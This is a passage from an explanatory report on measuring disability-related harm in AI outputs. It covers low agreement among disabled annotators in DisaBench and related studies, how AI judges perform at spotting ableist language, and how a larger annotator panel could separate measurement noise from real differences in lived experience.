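Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two people agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each said "harmful". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

The DisaBench annotators called an answer harmful 26.4% of the time. Two people doing so at random would both say "harmful" for 7% of answers and both say "safe" for 54%, so $p_e$ is about 0.61:

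$$\kappa = \frac{0.728 - 0.612}{1 - 0.612} \approx 0.30$$

Kim and colleagues report mean agreement of 0.31 across pairs of annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.72.

Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18). Disabled people plausibly disagree more about pity than about physical harm. However, the pity figure is based on 11 prompts and 33 answers, so its margin of error is roughly 0.4 in either direction, and the true figure could be as high as the average for the whole benchmark.

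### One objection or two

When few items attract objections, the rule for combining annotators matters even more. In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) took 300 questions from each of three tests of everyday reasoning that developers use on language models. Five of the researchers looked for questions whose official answer is impossible or very unlikely for someone who is autistic, has long COVID or has a vision impairment. For each condition, two of the five had it. One question is what people are if exercise seems foreign to them. The official answer is "lazy", but long COVID can make exercise physically intolerable.

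At least one annotator with the relevant disability objected to about 15.5% of the 900 questions, and the headline result counts all of these as ableist. When both annotators had to object, the reported total falls to 0.3% in each data set, or one question in 300.

The 0.3% seems too low, because both autistic annotators objected to 2.0% of the questions in one data set. If a question counts whenever both annotators with the same disability object, the detailed results imply 12 to 21 questions, or 1.3% to 2.3%, which is still about a tenth of the headline figure. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions. Its last column assumes that the two annotators objected equally often and independently.

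| Disability | At least one objection | Both objected | Both, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 65 | 10 | about 2 |
| Long COVID | 73 | 11 | about 2 |
| Vision impairment | 36 | 0 | fewer than 1 |

The autistic annotators and those with long COVID agreed more often than they would have by chance, so they shared some view of what was wrong. The annotators with vision impairments never objected to the same question. Halevy and colleagues suggest this is because glasses correct their sight in most situations, which also means their labels are little evidence of how blind people would judge the questions.

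The share of questions with at least one objection, 15.5%, depends on the size of the panel as well as on the questions. Each question received up to six relevant judgements, two for each disability. If every annotator had objected to 2.8% of questions at random, nearly 16% of questions would have received at least one objection. With ten annotators for each disability instead of two, that share would be 57%. Counting only questions that every annotator objected to has the opposite problem, because the share falls towards zero as the panel grows. It would be more informative to report that most of the flagged questions drew an objection from only one of the two annotators, and a small number from both.

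### What happens when AI does the annotating

If disabled annotators disagree this much, a developer might prefer an AI judge, which is cheaper and doesn't get tired. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, found some support for this among disabled people. They first asked 110 disabled participants to mark ableist wording in short stories about people with their own type of disability. Agreement was again low, with Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two annotators, ranging from 0.175 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.396 for the one about intellectual or learning disability.

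The researchers combined these comments into one human annotation per story and had GPT-4o write an AI version. More than 100 other disabled participants then judged both. They agreed with each annotator 72.3% of the time on average, but 43.9% preferred the AI's version overall, 23.4% preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference. Participants liked the AI's clear, consistent explanations, while many valued the human version for its emotional depth and its grounding in disabled people's lives.

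The "human" version combined several participants' comments, which GPT-4o summarised and the researchers then edited to restore the original wording. Participants complained that it was wordy and that its corrections didn't always match its explanations. Merging several people's views could easily produce both faults. The researchers also told participants that both versions came from AI. The preference therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o writes better annotations than a skilled disabled editor.

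Agreeing with an annotation is also easier than finding the problem unaided. One autistic participant saw no ableism in a story at first but agreed with some of the AI's points after reading its notes. That may be educational, but it means the 72.3% partly measures how persuasive the explanations were. To find out how much, Smith and colleagues could have included annotations that objected to harmless phrases and counted how often participants agreed with those.

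Models did much worse when they had to decide whether a sentence was ableist at all. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) compared four small open-weight models' labels for sentences about autism with labels that two autistic graduate students had validated. The models relied heavily on keywords. They marked sentences as ableist when autistic people described themselves as "aspies" or when a writer quoted a slur in order to reject it, and they accepted sentences that presented autism as a deficit. Telling a model to adopt an accepting or autistic point of view, or showing it sentences that people had already labelled, barely helped.

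The two results are compatible. Smith and colleagues chose stories in which disabled people had already found ableism and told GPT-4o to highlight every ableist phrase, so it seldom had to recognise harmless text. Rizvi and colleagues mixed ableist and harmless sentences, which is closer to what a moderation system sees. They tested models with seven to nine billion parameters. Far more capable models have since appeared, so the keyword errors may be less common now.

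A larger model can still give unreliable ratings. On the 175 ableist comments in Phutane and colleagues' 2024 study, Claude's average rating was 8.23 and Gemini's was 5.49, a difference nearly three times the gap between disabled and non-disabled people's ratings. Claude also gave 6.6 to a comment explaining that a certain word is a slur, while disabled raters gave the comment 1.33.

In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) later tested newer models on 100 comments from the same collection. Gemini's average rating for the ableist comments was now 9.32, the highest of the eight models. The model was different and the prompts and rating scale had changed slightly, but a developer who used Gemini as a judge in both years might have concluded that online comments had become much more ableist. All eight models also judged the comments less harshly in Hindi than in English.

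Disagreement among human annotators makes it hard to score AI judges fairly. Halevy and colleagues counted a question as ableist if either of two annotators with the relevant disability objected to it, and GPT-4o mini identified only 1% to 3% of the questions flagged by the autistic annotators. But on average, each autistic annotator objected to only about 27% of the questions the other had flagged. For a model, 27% is a more realistic target than 100%, though GPT-4o mini was still far below it.

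### Noise or a difference in experience

Low agreement among annotators could reflect measurement noise or real differences in experience. Annotators get tired, misread instructions or waver over borderline cases, and might answer differently a week later. But one blind person may also find praise for making coffee demeaning while another finds it harmless, and both may give the same answer every time. Either explanation could account for the result in Smith and colleagues' research, where a third of participants objected to a sentence in which a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews.

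In the 2024 study, disabled and non-disabled raters differed only on the ableist comments, which is good evidence that experience matters. Halevy and colleagues also found more agreement between the two autistic annotators on one data set (a kappa of 0.29) than among those who weren't autistic (0.01), though the 0.29 comes from a single pair of people.

The evidence from India is more mixed. Phutane and Vashistha compared 130 disabled people in the United States with 45 in India. The Indian participants gave ableist comments a higher average rating (6.97 against 6.47), but they rated harmless comments higher too, by a wider margin (2.43 against 1.12), so they may have used the scale differently. Their explanations are better evidence of a cultural difference, because they paid more attention to the speaker's intention and relationship to the disabled person, and often wanted to educate the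 speaker.

Some of the disagreement in DisaBench may come from differences in how strict the annotators were. The four annotators' median harm ratings for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Two people who agree that one answer is worse than another can still draw the line between "safe" and "harmful" in different places, and they will then disagree about every answer that falls between their two lines.

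None of these studies reports asking annotators to label the same material twice, the most direct way to measure noise. The results from vision-impaired annotators in Halevy and colleagues' study could reflect noise, differences between two people's lives, or both. Experience probably explains part of the disagreement, particularly about pity and erasure, but nobody yet knows how much.

### Reporting results under each reading

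If the disagreement is noise, the remedy is to average more people's labels. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable an average of $k$ annotators would be if a single annotator's reliability is $R$:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

With DisaBench's mean kappa of 0.31 as a rough value for $R$, a developer would need about nine annotators per answer to reach 0.8, a common target. For pity, which has a kappa of 0.09, the developer would need about 40. The developer could then report one harm rate with a margin of error.

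If annotators disagree because their experiences differ, the same average would be precise but misleading. For example, if eight of ten blind annotators and two of ten autistic annotators object to an answer, the overall rate of 50% describes neither group. A single disability category hides differences in selection rates in the same way. Majority voting can be worse, because on a panel of ten with two Deaf members, the other eight could outvote them on an answer about sign language. The developer should instead report each group's results and keep "disputed" as a separate category.

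Because annotators differ in strictness, researchers should compare models within each annotator's labels. If every annotator finds more harm in one model's answers than in another's, the ranking is sound even when the annotators' harm rates are far apart.

Until researchers know which explanation matters most, they can publish the number of annotators, their level of agreement, and harm rates under several rules, as in the table of DisaBench results. Kim and colleagues plan to release their prompts and the models' answers but not the individual labels, to protect annotators' privacy. Releasing only the number of objections to each answer would reveal less about individuals and let others recalculate the rates.

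Some answers are harmful whatever annotators think of them. If advice leads someone to touch a hot pan, they will be burned, and a developer should correct it even if only one person notices the problem. Disagreement among annotators matters more when the harm lies in how people receive an answer, as with a pitying one.

### What a larger panel would have to show

A larger panel should first label a sample of answers twice, several weeks apart. If people contradicted their own earlier labels about as often as they contradicted one another, most of the disagreement would be noise. But if they repeated 95% of their own labels and matched other people's only 73% of the time, the differences between people would be real.

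The panel would then need enough people with each disability to show whether shared experience predicts agreement. If 60% of one group and 40% of another objected to an answer, researchers would need about 97 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. If the figures were 80% and 40%, they would need about 23 in each. DisaBench's four annotators were too few for either comparison.

Studies would have to recruit beyond the people who have taken part so far. DisaBench drew its workshop participants from an employee network. Halevy and colleagues labelled the questions themselves, and everyone in Smith and colleagues' research had a degree and some training in diversity or disability. People who lack that training, or who need support to complete a survey, might object to different things. Researchers should also adapt the same questions to each disability, so that a difference in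 harm rates can't come from one group having harder questions.

The same panel could test AI judges on a mix of harmful and harmless answers. An AI judge would be good enough for routine checks if it predicted the views of, say, blind annotators as well as one blind annotator predicts another's. It would have to pass this test separately for each group, and again whenever the developer changed the model.

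Gadiraju and colleagues paid each participant $450 for about three hours. At that rate, 97 people from each of five disability groups would cost about $218,000, plus a further payment to anyone who returned for the second round of labelling.
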